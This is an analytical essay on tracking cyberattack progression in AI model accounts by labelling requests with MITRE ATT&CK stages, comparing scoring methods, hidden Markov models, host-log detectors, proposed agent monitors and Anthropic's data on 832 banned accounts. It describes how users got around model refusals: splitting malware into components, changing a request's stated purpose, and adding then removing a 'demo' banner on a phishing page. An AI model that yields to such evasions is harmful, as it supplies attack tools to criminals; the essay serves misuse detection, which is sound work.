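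Network defenders have begun to measure how strong their evidence is. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, worked with companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike on a confidence score for detections of techniques that could be malicious or benign. The project also identifies the minimum records a defender needs to detect a technique. An AI provider could similarly record whether a label is based on a prompt, an output or a tool result, and treat a label based only on a prompt as weaker evidence that anything happened.

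### Tactic or technique

A tactic label is easier to assign consistently than one of ATT&CK's 706 techniques and sub-techniques, because two analysts who disagree about the exact sub-technique may still agree that the user is trying to learn how a network is laid out. Many of the 706 will also rarely appear, so a provider will have few examples of them to check its labeller against.

The loss of detail can be serious, though. Resource Development covers both renting a server and writing malware, so a provider that records only the tactic can't tell which one an account asked for.

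The level can vary between stages. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an AI-assisted attack step by step and sets the level separately for each step. It keeps Reconnaissance at the tactic level because the attacker's chance of success is already close to 100%, Initial Access because the scenario needs only one technique, and Execution because none of the alternatives seem particularly relevant to language models.

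Those reasons suit a model that estimates an attacker's chances. For a provider that labels requests, the better test is whether the techniques under a tactic warrant different levels of concern. The techniques under Resource Development clearly do.

### What the code is for, and where its author is

When a labeller gives the copying script 0.8 for Lateral Movement, the label could describe the script's purpose, meaning that it would probably help an intruder spread through a network. The label could also describe the user's position in an attack, meaning that the user is probably spreading through a network now.

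A stage label can be right about a script's purpose far more often than about the user's position in an attack. Suppose 1,000 accounts ask for the copying script. Administrators run 995 of them and attackers run five, and two of those attackers are already inside a victim's network. The label Lateral Movement correctly describes the script's purpose for all 1,000 accounts, but the user's position for only two.

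OpenAI's October 2025 case on Russian-speaking malware developers shows how easily a reader could confuse asking for an attack tool with using one. The users wanted a remote access trojan, password stealers and ways to avoid detection. OpenAI linked them to criminal groups partly because it saw them post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the users asked for components instead, which OpenAI thinks they probably assembled into malware elsewhere. OpenAI's models didn't run any of the tools, and the company couldn't verify what the users did outside its platform.

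The last column of this table applies ATT&CK's definitions to OpenAI's examples and isn't part of OpenAI's own labelling.

| What the accounts asked for | OpenAI's label | Tactic the finished tool would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that loads and runs a program in memory | Payload crafting | Execution or Stealth |
| Obfuscation that changes how a program looks to antivirus software | Anomaly detection evasion | Stealth |
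| Code that extracts saved passwords from browsers | Post-compromise activity | Credential Access |
| Command-and-control servers and tunnels | Infrastructure profiling | Command and Control |

A provider that labelled these requests by purpose would record at least three tactics, all of which attackers usually use after reaching a victim. But everything OpenAI saw the users do was preparation. The label "post-compromise" describes when a password stealer becomes useful, and the person writing one may not have compromised anyone.

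ATT&CK has separate entries for making a tool and using it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Develop Capabilities* (2020) covers writing malware and belongs to Resource Development. Its examples include payloads, "post-compromise tools", packers and command-and-control protocols, which is close to what the Russian-speaking developers wanted. *Credentials from Password Stores* covers taking passwords from a browser. A labeller could reasonably assign a request for password-stealing code to either entry, and the choice determines whether the account appears to be at the beginning of an attack or well into one.

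A request to obfuscate a program can fit more than one attack stage, or none. A packer is a utility that compresses or encrypts a program so that its file looks different. Writing one for an attack is Resource Development, but MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020) puts the use of software packing under Stealth. A user who asks for help with a packer might be hiding malware from a victim's antivirus software or preparing malware for a later attack. They might also work for a software company that wants to make its product harder to copy.

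Attackers may also still be writing malware after an attack has begun. MITRE's examples of malware development include the destructive attacks in Poland in 2025, in which the attackers noticed that the victims' security software had detected their malware, modified it, and tried to run the new version the same day. If they had asked an AI model for the changes, Resource Development would have been the right label for the request, even though the attack was already under way.

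A provider therefore needs to record purpose and position separately, along with the evidence for the position. Useful evidence includes output that the user pastes from a live system, questions about machines the user can already reach, and the results of an agent's commands. Most requests for code will have no such evidence, so the position should stay blank. Copying it from the purpose field would turn every request for a password stealer into a report of a break-in.

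### Stage, intent and capability

Even an accurate record of purpose and position leaves out the user's intent (what they plan to do with the model's help) and capability (what the help enables them to do), both of which a provider would want to know.

Linder and colleagues show how much capability can vary within a stage. They compare two requests for a way to make software start automatically, one when a user logs in to a Windows computer and the other when a Cisco Meraki network device boots. Both fall under the same ATT&CK technique and the same kill-chain phase, installation. Security experts rated the Windows request low-risk, fairly common among legitimate users and simple enough for someone with one to three years' experience. They rated the Cisco request medium-risk and fairly uncommon, and thought it needed ten or more years' experience. A provider with only the stage labels would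 have no reason to treat the two requests differently.

Requests with the same stage label can have different intents. Linder and colleagues also tested a request to search a company's cloud storage for files whose names suggested passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction and complied with another. The actions were identical, so their stage labels would be too. The experts who rated prompts for the framework therefore ignored what users said about their purpose. Linder and colleagues warn that matching a prompt to an ATT&CK technique doesn't imply malicious intent.

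A user can also gain a dangerous capability without meaning to. Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced person who accidentally produces a working, self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Their risk score adds its components rather than multiplying them, so a lack of intent doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

For prompts that attack AI systems themselves, *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025) similarly separates an attacker's objective from the techniques in the prompt, because objectives are "rarely visible in prompts". Analysts label the techniques first and infer the objective only if the context supports it. The same order makes sense for stage labels.

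Isak and Dressman go further and argue that a detector should concentrate on capability. A user can easily restate their intent, for example by claiming to be a student with a class project. It is harder to disguise what the model produces, because the attacker needs the output to work. In one of their experiments, the prompts described moving a website, writing a password-reset email and cleaning up demonstration content. The outputs could be combined into a phishing kit, with a copy of an organisation's login page and an email that linked to it. Their detector reads only the assistant's outputs.

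The argument is persuasive that outputs can be used to find out what an account has obtained, but they can't be used to tell a tester from a criminal. A company that tests its client's staff with imitation phishing emails needs the same login page and email as a criminal. Isak and Dressman accept that intent matters, and propose tracking it as a separate signal that an organisation can combine with capability as it sees fit.

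Attackers can disguise outputs too, at least for a while. In the same experiment, the model was asked to put a yellow "demo" banner on the login page. The banner was meant to make a refusal less likely, and a later session removed it. Anyone who looked only at the earlier session's output would have seen a page labelled as a demo.

A detector that uses only outputs also misses refused requests. OpenAI's models refused the Russian-speaking developers' direct requests for exploits and a keylogger, a program that records what a victim types. Those requests were some of the clearest evidence of what the developers wanted. A provider would do better to label refused requests by their wording, and to rely mainly on outputs and tool results when the model complied.

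Network defenders face the same difficulty with their own logs. Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, use that name for ATT&CK techniques whose observable features aren't enough to determine intent. One of their examples is System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016), in which someone looks up a computer's network settings. They propose three kinds of context that can help a defender decide:

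- **Peripheral-level context** comes from outside the network, such as intelligence about groups that are attacking the defender's industry.
- **Chain-level context** comes from other techniques that occur before, after or at the same time.
- **Technique-level context** concerns the action itself: who did it and with what privileges, what commands they used, when they did it and which systems they touched.

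An AI provider can get some peripheral context from threat intelligence, as OpenAI did when an outside source warned it about SweetSpecter. Most technique-level context is in the logs of whatever network the script runs on, so a provider whose user only asks for code won't have it. Chain-level context is the easiest to obtain, because the provider already has the account's other requests. In the invented example, those include the account list before the copying script and the upload after it, but both would be just as useful to an administrator setting up backups.

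## What counts as progression through the stages

The hypothetical account whose owner may have been setting up backups made five requests, labelled Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Discovery, Lateral Movement and Exfiltration (sequence A). Suppose another account's requests are labelled Exfiltration, Discovery, Reconnaissance, Discovery and Lateral Movement, in that order (sequence B). Which account has progressed further depends on how the provider computes progression, which it can do in at least four ways.

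### Four measures

An account's labels, in time order, are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, with one label per request. Two of the measures below also need an order for the tactics. MITRE doesn't rank the tactics, so the provider has to. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors handle time, likewise describes stage orders as design choices of individual systems. Here r(s) is the position of tactic s in MITRE's printed list, from 1 for Reconnaissance to 15 for Impact.

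- **Latest stage reached:** M = max r(sᵢ), the position of the furthest tactic that has appeared so far.
- **Distinct stages:** D = the size of the set {s₁, …, sₙ}, which counts each tactic once however often it appears.
- **Forward steps:** F = the number of requests, from the second onwards, for which r(sᵢ) > r(sᵢ₋₁). Dividing F by n − 1 gives the share of steps that go forward.
- **Share of components:** C = |K ∩ H| / |K|, where K is the set of parts that a known attack needs and H is the set of parts the account has obtained.

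Suppose a phishing kit needs a copied login page, an email that links to it and a server to store the stolen passwords. An account that has obtained the page and the email has two thirds of the components. Nobody can compute this fraction for A or B, because their labels don't record what either user obtained. The other three measures need only the labels.

| Measure | A | B | What a provider might conclude |
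|---|---|---|---|
| Latest stage reached | 14 (Exfiltration) | 14 (Exfiltration) | Both users are close to stealing data |
| Distinct stages | 5 | 4 | Both accounts cover a good part of an attack, A slightly more |
| Forward steps | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | A is advancing, while B is moving back and forth |

The latest stage reached can never fall, and a single wrong label can raise it. B reached its maximum with its first request, so a provider relying on this measure would have sent B to an analyst at once and A only after the fifth request.

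The number of distinct stages doesn't depend on the order of the requests, which helps if attackers prepare their tools in no particular order. But the number also rises with the age of the account, so a security consultant who has used a model for two years will probably have asked about most of the 15 tactics.

Forward steps separate A from B most clearly, but counting them can understate an intruder's progress. An intruder who explores a machine, moves to the next one and explores again might produce the labels Discovery and Lateral Movement in alternation, three times each. Only three of the five steps between those labels go forward, although the intruder has reached three more machines. The count also depends on the chosen order. A request about a command-and-control server followed by one about gathering files is a step back in MITRE's list, but a step forward in Lockheed Martin's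 kill chain, where gathering files falls under actions on objectives, the stage after command and control.

When a request has several labels, the provider also needs a rule for which one to use. Suppose the copying script in A is labelled both Execution and Lateral Movement. The step from Discovery to that request counts as forward if the provider uses the later stage and backward if it uses the earlier one.

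A has the top score on all three measures, or shares it, although the person behind it may be an administrator.

### Markov chains

Counting forward steps gives every step the same weight, so moving from Reconnaissance to Resource Development counts as much as jumping from Reconnaissance to Exfiltration. A Markov chain gives each step its own probability. It is a model in which the next stage depends only on the current one:

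aᵢⱼ = P(next stage is j | current stage is i)

An analyst can estimate these probabilities by counting. If another label followed Discovery 200 times in past attacks, and 50 of those labels were Lateral Movement, the estimated probability of the step from Discovery to Lateral Movement is 0.25. The probability of a longer sequence, given its first stage, is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

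That product means little until the provider compares it with ordinary behaviour. Suppose attackers go from Discovery to Lateral Movement with probability 0.25 and from there to Exfiltration with probability 0.2, while both probabilities are 0.1 for ordinary accounts. The probability of taking both steps is then 0.05 for an attacker and 0.01 for an ordinary account. Attackers are five times as likely to take them, but this is still weak evidence of an attack if attackers are rare.

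Researchers have built chains like this for attacks on networks. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) models an attack in one-hour steps, and at each step the attacker can advance, be caught or stay in place. Some of the probabilities come from expert opinion, so such a model can be more precise than the evidence behind it. *TPPR* (2025) uses recurring patterns of tactics and techniques to connect suspicious events that would otherwise look isolated.

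*ADAPTD* (2026) accounts for intruders who repeat tactics by combining an ATT&CK tactic with a particular part of the network in each state of its chain. Lateral Movement in one part leads to Initial Access in a neighbouring part, so returning to an "earlier" tactic counts as an advance. An AI provider would struggle to copy this because it seldom knows which machine a request concerns. Without that information, it would record the same two or three labels repeating in a cycle.

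### Hidden Markov models

A plain Markov chain treats the labels as the attacker's actual stages, whereas a hidden Markov model treats the true stages as unobserved and the labels as noisy evidence of them. The hidden model suits this problem because a script's purpose can differ from the stage its author has reached, and the model uses the purpose of each request only as a clue to the user's stage.

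In a small invented example, an attacker is either preparing or already inside a victim's network. The labels Reconnaissance and Resource Development count as early, and all other labels count as late.

- At the first request, the attacker is preparing with probability 0.9 and inside with probability 0.1.
- Between requests, a preparing attacker gets inside with probability 0.2, and an attacker who is inside goes back to preparing with probability 0.1.
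- A preparing attacker's request gets a late label 30% of the time, because people write tools before they need them. For an attacker who is inside, the figure is 80%.

The account's three requests are labelled early, late and late. For each request, the forward algorithm first allows for a change of position and then multiplies by the probability of the label.

After the first request, the figure for preparing is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and for inside it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. At the second request, an attacker who is inside either just got in or was already there, which gives 0.63 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.144. The late label has probability 0.8 for someone inside, so the new figure for inside is 0.144 × 0.8 = 0.115. The same steps give 0.506 × 0.3 = 0.152 for preparing.

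| Request | Label | Preparing | Inside | Probability of being inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | 0.630 | 0.020 | 3% |
| 2 | Late | 0.152 | 0.115 | 43% |
| 3 | Late | 0.040 | 0.107 | 73% |

After one late-stage label, the attacker is still more likely to be preparing than to be inside. A second late-stage label makes being inside more likely. If the third label had been early-stage, the probability of being inside would have fallen to 22%, but the latest stage reached would not have changed.

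The 73% estimates how far an attack has gone, assuming that the user is an attacker. The last row gives the probability that an attacker would produce these three labels, which is 0.040 + 0.107 = 0.147. Suppose each of an administrator's labelled requests has a 40% chance of being early and a 60% chance of being late, regardless of the requests before it. The probability of early, late, late is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The two probabilities are almost equal, so the labels provide almost no evidence about whether the account belongs to an attacker, and a provider that reported only the 73% would leave this out.

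An attack's stage is also harder to estimate when several attacks run at once. *Architectures for Detecting Interleaved Multi-stage Network Attacks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Shawly, Elghariani and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate model for each known type of attack. Each model treats the attack's stages as hidden states and estimates the current one from the alerts of an intrusion detection system, software that flags suspicious network traffic. In one example, an attack on a database has reached its fourth stage when an alert arrives for a ping, a message that checks whether a machine responds. Pings belong to the first stage of that attack, but this one may come from a different attack running at the same time. The alert makes the estimate of the current stage less certain.

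Shawly and colleagues propose two designs. One sends a model back to its first stage when an unrelated alert arrives, and the other separates the alerts by attack before they reach the models. The reset would work badly for an AI provider because most requests in most accounts have nothing to do with an attack, and each of them would push the estimate back to the start. A simpler approach would be to leave unlabelled requests out of the sequence and separate the rest by project where the conversation makes that possible.

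### Time windows and old evidence

A chain that advances once per request treats a one-minute gap between requests the same as a one-month gap. A provider can account for time by advancing the chain at fixed intervals, using a time window, or giving older evidence less weight.

With a window, only labels from the last W days count. With decay, every label counts, but its weight halves after each half-life of h days. For distinct stages, the decayed score is

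D(h) = Σ 2^(−aₜ/h)

where the sum runs over the tactics that have appeared and aₜ is the number of days since tactic t last did.

Suppose the five requests in A came five days apart. On the day of the last one, the plain count is 5. A seven-day window contains only Lateral Movement and Exfiltration, so the count is 2. With a half-life of five days the score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.9, and with a half-life of 20 days it is about 3.6. An attacker who waits longer between requests therefore gets a lower score. A long half-life reduces that advantage, but it also combines a consultant's unrelated projects into one score.

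Some network detectors have used time windows that were too short. Heinzl and Nissl describe a system called CrossGuard, which examined activity in 15-minute windows, although the attack steps in its own test network came 45 to 75 minutes apart. No window could hold two consecutive steps, and CrossGuard relied on other software to connect them.

Storage also limits how long a progression can be tracked. In *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, Hassan, Bates and Marino surveyed five leading commercial tools that monitor individual computers and found that they typically kept only a few days of logs, while intruders can stay in a network for months. The researchers shrank the stored graph of events by 63% on average by deleting records that could no longer connect one alert to another. An AI provider could similarly keep dated stage labels after deleting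 the conversations, but it could then no longer correct a label by rereading the request.

### Stage detection from alerts and host logs

For years, researchers have matched network alerts and host logs (records of what programs do on a computer) to attack stages. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) assigns possible stages to alerts, then connects the alerts using a state machine, a diagram of which stage may follow which. The resulting graphs show analysts possible attacks among many separate alerts.

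HOLMES (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known system that works from host logs. It converts the log into a graph that connects each program to the programs it launched, the files it read or wrote and the addresses it contacted. Rules then match parts of the graph to seven stages: initial compromise, establishing a foothold, privilege escalation, internal reconnaissance, lateral movement, completing the mission and cleaning up.

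Most of the rules have a prerequisite. For example, when a program reads a sensitive file, HOLMES counts it as internal reconnaissance only if the graph connects that program closely enough to an earlier initial compromise. The time elapsed since the compromise doesn't matter, so an attacker gains nothing by working slowly.

HOLMES then scores each group of connected steps:

score = S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇

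Sᵢ is the severity of the worst step found in stage i, scored as 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical, or 1 if the stage is missing. The weights wᵢ rise from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last. One test attack had a critical initial compromise, a low-severity foothold and a medium-severity clean-up, so its score was 10^1.1 × 2^1.2 × 6^1.7, or about 608. The score is a version of the distinct-stages measure that also gives weight to severity and slightly more weight to later stages. Adding a medium-severity stage multiplies the score by between 7 and 21, depending on the stage.

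Milajerdi and colleagues tested HOLMES on nine attacks that professional testers carried out for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The lowest attack score was 608, for an unfinished attack that did no harm, and the highest score for benign activity was 338. Any threshold between those scores separates all the attacks from the benign activity, but the researchers could only find that range after seeing the scores.

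The two-week live test of HOLMES is better evidence because the researchers set the threshold, 1,378, beforehand. They noticed no missed attacks, though an attack as incomplete as the one that scored 608 would have fallen below the threshold. HOLMES raised some false alarms when system administrators logged in remotely from addresses that it did not classify as trusted. A further two weeks of harmless activity produced no false alarms.

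*From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a later evaluation in which HOLMES's recall was between 74% and 98% on DARPA data but only 23% on industry data. HOLMES traces attacks starting from untrusted outside addresses, and some of the malicious programs in the industry data never contacted one directly.

RapSheet, a system by Hassan and colleagues, groups connected alerts and finds the longest series of them, not necessarily consecutive, that follows the order of MITRE's tactics. It then multiplies the risk scores of the alerts in that series. By this method, the longest series is five in A and three in B (Reconnaissance, Discovery, Lateral Movement). An attacker can't shorten the series by adding requests from earlier stages. If the user behind A had asked another Reconnaissance question before each of the last three requests, only four of seven steps would go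 forward, but the longest series would still be five.

RapSheet was tested on a week of data from 34 computers at the security company Symantec, with simulated attacks on three of them. Symantec's own tool raised 58,096 alerts, of which 1,104 (1.9%) came from the attacks. RapSheet combined the alerts into 681 groups, five of which were real attacks. With the ordered score, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen false alarm about 99% of the time, compared with 79% when the scores of all the alerts in a group were multiplied. A threshold that caught all five attacks also flagged 2.2% of the harmless groups, or about 15, so roughly a quarter of the flagged groups were real attacks.

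This is the most direct evidence that order helps, but it comes from only five attacks, three of which were variations on a single simulation. The comparison also changes more than the order, because multiplying every alert's score favours busy machines, while RapSheet leaves out many alerts when it picks the longest series. Hassan and colleagues didn't compare RapSheet with a count of distinct stages.

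### Language models as investigators

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to read host logs and organise the findings by attack stage. *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a model a library of known attack behaviour, sorted by kill-chain phase. Starting from an alert, the system looks up similar behaviour in the library, decides which nearby events belong to the attack and continues from those events. Across 15 attack scenarios, it had an average recall of 97.1% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Recall fell to 80.5% on a type of attack that was new to the system. It is designed to reconstruct attacks after the fact, not to block them.

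Sun and colleagues' system, SHIELD, also names the tactics involved. Its average precision was 98% on DARPA data, 96% on a second dataset and 69% on a third. These figures measure how often what it flagged as malicious really was, and detecting an attack is easier than assigning its parts to the right stages.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, measured how well their system, ANCHOR, found traces of an attack and, separately, how well it assigned them to stages. ANCHOR examines suspicious activity in 15-minute windows and carries a memory from one window to the next, including the attack stages it has confirmed so far. Only findings that the model rates highly suspicious enter the memory, so that an early mistake is less likely to distort later analysis. In one DARPA dataset, ANCHOR found 14 of the 16 known traces of the attack but put only six in a correct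 stage. In another, it found all seven and put four in a correct stage.

Without the memory or any information about normal activity on the system, the model found seven of the 16 traces and placed two. Information about normal activity improved the number found the most, because without it a model can mistake routine activity for part of an attack. OCR-APT, an earlier language-model system, had no such information, and its reports described routine use of vmstat and lsof, two standard system-monitoring tools, as reconnaissance.

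An AI provider that labels requests could make the same mistake with a network engineer's everyday questions. The account's history might show what is normal for that user, but a new account has no history. If labels are wrong as often as ANCHOR's were, a count of forward steps is mostly noise, because every wrong label can affect two steps.

### Acts on a machine and requests for help

These systems all use records of things that happened on a victim's computer, while a prompt shows only what somebody wanted.

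Heinzl and Nissl distinguish the time of an event from the time when its record reaches the analyst. A provider knows accurately when each request was made, but the corresponding act may come minutes or months later, or never. The user behind B may have written the upload tool first because it was the hardest part. If the user carried out the theft last, the acts would run Discovery, Reconnaissance, Discovery, Lateral Movement and Exfiltration, and three of the four steps would go forward instead of two. A student on a course that follows MITRE's list would make requests in which every step goes forward, without attacking a network.

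Prompts also lack the connections that HOLMES depends on, such as a log entry showing that one program launched another. Two requests from the same account may have nothing in common except the user. The provider can look for shared details, such as the same server name or a script that the user brings back for changes, but many requests won't have any.

Missing steps are another problem. Neither A nor B includes Initial Access, perhaps because the user broke in without a model's help. A provider that applied HOLMES's prerequisites would discard the Discovery and Lateral Movement labels, because nothing connects them to a break-in. Heinzl and Nissl warn against treating the absence of a record as proof that an event didn't happen unless the records are known to be complete, and a provider's records never are.

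The provider's records come closest to host logs when a model works as an agent and runs commands itself. The records then show when each action happened, and the output of one command may feed the next. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a monitor for this setting. It would sit between an agent and its tools and use a hidden Markov model to assign each tool call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection (of malicious instructions), escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. In the model, forward moves are more likely than backward ones, and jumps of more than two stages are unlikely. Detection rules would then examine the last ten calls, because the documented attacks took four to seven calls.

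Nobody has yet built ChainWatch. Narayan and colleagues found no suitable labelled sessions to test the design on, so they traced five known attacks through it by hand, using illustrative values. Two of the five include a jump of three stages, which is a warning sign under one of the rules. But the hidden Markov model gives such jumps a low probability, so it might assign the call to an earlier stage and prevent the warning. The attacks also differ from those a provider looks for in its users' accounts, because in several of them the user is the victim of a malicious tool or web page.

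In one of the five scenarios, an attacker with access to a banking agent checks the balance, lists the existing payees, adds a new one and transfers money to it. ChainWatch would warn at the third call and block the fourth. A customer paying a new supplier would make the same four calls.

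## What stage labels showed about 832 banned accounts

The ChainWatch team had no labelled sessions from real attackers to test it on. An AI provider can get such data from the accounts it bans. Guru and colleagues assigned ATT&CK techniques and a risk score to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. Their data can be used to check whether accounts with late-stage labels were more dangerous than the rest.

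### From account to labels

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. Guru and colleagues selected them from a larger group banned for the same reason that year, choosing the accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to identify techniques.

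For each account, Anthropic wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the techniques it described and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all 14 of that version's tactics and 482 different techniques. About 1% of the observations came from MITRE's separate catalogue for phones.

Suppose a summary describes a user who built a program to collect saved browser passwords, hid it from antivirus software and made it compress the results. A labeller could extract four techniques: Malware Development, Credentials from Password Stores, Obfuscated Files or Information, and Archive Collected Data. The labels would be the same if the user had done the work in reverse order or had asked for each part twenty times. Anthropic seems to have counted each technique roughly once per account, since the study recorded just under 17 observations per account and the median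 account used 16 different techniques.

Guru and colleagues don't report how often a second labeller would have chosen the same techniques. Small differences between techniques should therefore carry little weight.

### The ARiES risk score

The risk score is called ARiES, short for AI Risk Enablement Score, and runs from 0 to 100. It has three parts.

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
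| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, matches with threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm, and the risk of the interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or potential consequences |

"Vulnerability" here refers to Anthropic's own model and products, not to flaws in a victim's software. The programming interface (API) and Claude Code score highest for interface because they can automate actions. Claude grades the user's technical sophistication from the prompts and tool use.

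Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. ARiES adds them, so the person who built a self-spreading exploit by accident still scores above zero. Scores of 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, for example, add up to 45, but multiplying them would give 0. Guru and colleagues accept that the total therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

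Adding the three scores also hides differences between accounts with the same total. A declared criminal who got little useful help might score 35, 5 and 5, which also adds up to 45. A provider would probably want to treat these two people differently, so it needs the three scores as well as the sum.

### Much malware, little lateral movement

Most of the accounts used Claude to develop malware or other tools, and to hide them.

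| Label | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (tactic) | 84.4% |
| Develop Capabilities (T1587) | 69% |
| Malware Development (T1587.001), part of the above | 67% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) | 54.9% |
| Process Injection (T1055), running code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral Movement (tactic) | 6.5% |

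Lateral movement was even rarer as a share of observations, at 0.7%. Privilege escalation made up 2.4%, and exfiltration and impact 2.8% each. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a company's accounts and computers, were also less common than their importance in real intrusions would suggest.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models mainly to prepare, and less once they are inside a network. This is plausible, but it depends on how one reads the labels. The labels Data from Local System, Impair Defenses and Process Injection all describe actions on a machine the attacker has already reached. If the labels showed how far each user had got in an attack, more than half of the accounts would have belonged to people already inside a victim's system.

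A better explanation is that many of the labels describe what a piece of code was for. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which analysed an earlier cut of the same data, says the labels cover both users who wrote code to perform a technique and users who had the model carry it out. The share of accounts with a late-stage label is therefore at best a rough guide to how many had broken in.

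Readers of the study have disagreed about what the label Data from Local System means. Guru and colleagues take it to mean harvesting data from compromised systems. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, describe it as attackers taking data from their own systems, and count it as something a victim can't observe. They work for Vectra, a company that sells network detection. More than half of the accounts have this label, which indicates that a break-in had already happened only under the first interpretation.

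Anthropic's bans may also partly explain the low figure for lateral movement. If Anthropic bans an account while its user is still writing malware, that account can't be used later to ask about moving through a network. The 6.5% is the share of accounts that had reached lateral movement by the time they were banned, so it gives little evidence of how many would have reached it without a ban.

MITRE has split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so many of these accounts would now have two labels instead of one. In the published figures, 64.7% of accounts used obfuscation and 54.9% impaired defences, but only 84.4% did anything in the old category, so at least 35% did both.

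### Which labels went with a high score

The 54 accounts with lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that was nearly as strong a marker of high risk.

The number of techniques an account used was a much weaker guide to its risk score. The correlation was r = 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, while the espionage campaign of November 2025, which scored the maximum of 100, used 30.

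Skill made little difference to the number of techniques a user employed. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. A model can supply knowledge that the user lacks, so a long list of techniques is no longer good evidence that the user is an expert.

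The interface an account used also did little to predict its risk. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, but accounts that used only chat, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is odd because the risk formula gives more points for using the API and Claude Code. Either the extra points were too few to make a detectable difference, or chat users scored higher on other parts of the formula.

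Lateral Movement was the strongest marker of risk in Anthropic's data, which is another reason not to treat MITRE's order of stages as a scale of danger. Exfiltration and Impact come later in that order but were weaker markers, so ranking accounts by the latest stage reached would put an account that reached either one above an account that stopped at Lateral Movement. They may be weaker because malware developers often build in a way to send data out long before they have a victim, while help with moving between a company's machines is most useful to someone already on one of them.

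Certain techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts:

- logging in to other machines through remote services
- using valid accounts
- extracting passwords from an operating system
- compressing stolen data
- installing web shells

These are more specific than tactic labels, and most require access to a victim. But fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote services such as Remote Desktop, so at least one of these ratios is based on very few accounts.

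The number of highest-risk accounts is probably small too. Verizon reports that Anthropic rated less than 1% of the 793 accounts in the earlier dataset as High or Critical, which is at most seven accounts. Most of the 54 accounts with lateral movement must therefore have been rated Medium or Low. A provider that treated every lateral movement label as a sign of an exceptional attacker would usually be wrong by Anthropic's ratings.

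### Whether the score and the labels share evidence

A correlation between labels and risk scores means less if both are based on the same facts. Suppose a user asks Claude for help moving from one server in a hospital to another. The summary mentions this request, so the account gets the Lateral Movement label. The request can also raise the risk score, because it shows expertise (threat), draws on the model's ability to help (vulnerability) and involves a real victim (impact). The label would then correlate with a high score even if it added no new information for an investigator.

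The gap is only about 10 points, which an account could gain by earning a third of the available impact points. An investigator who sees that a user is already inside a hospital's network has good reason to award those points.

Guru and colleagues recognised the problem for technical sophistication. They removed that component from the score and found that its correlation with the rest was only r = 0.28. When they ranked the accounts again without it, the top six stayed in the same order, and the old and new rankings of all 832 had a correlation of 0.96, so the high scores don't depend on Claude's grading of skill.

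That check covers only one ingredient of the threat part, which is worth 35 points. The study doesn't report a similar test for impact, the part that lateral movement seems most likely to affect. It is also unclear whether techniques count directly toward the account scores. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells as carrying "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If this means that the formula gives these techniques extra points, the formula itself produces part of the result. It could also mean only that accounts with these techniques had high average scores.

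A cleaner test would compare the labels with something that played no part in the score, such as whether a victim later confirmed a break-in. Failing that, Anthropic could have one group of analysts assign the labels and another judge the consequences without seeing the labels. Until someone runs one of these tests, the result shows only that accounts with lateral movement rate as more worrying under Anthropic's method. That is still useful for deciding which cases to investigate first.

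### The rise between the two half-years

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues link the rise to users, including some with low or moderate skill, who asked for more help inside networks.

The techniques changed in the direction they describe, but not by much.

| Technique | Change in the second half-year |
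|---|---|
| Account Discovery | Up 8.9% |
| Automated Exfiltration | Up 6.2% |
| Phishing | Down 8.6% |
| Develop Capabilities | Down 12% |

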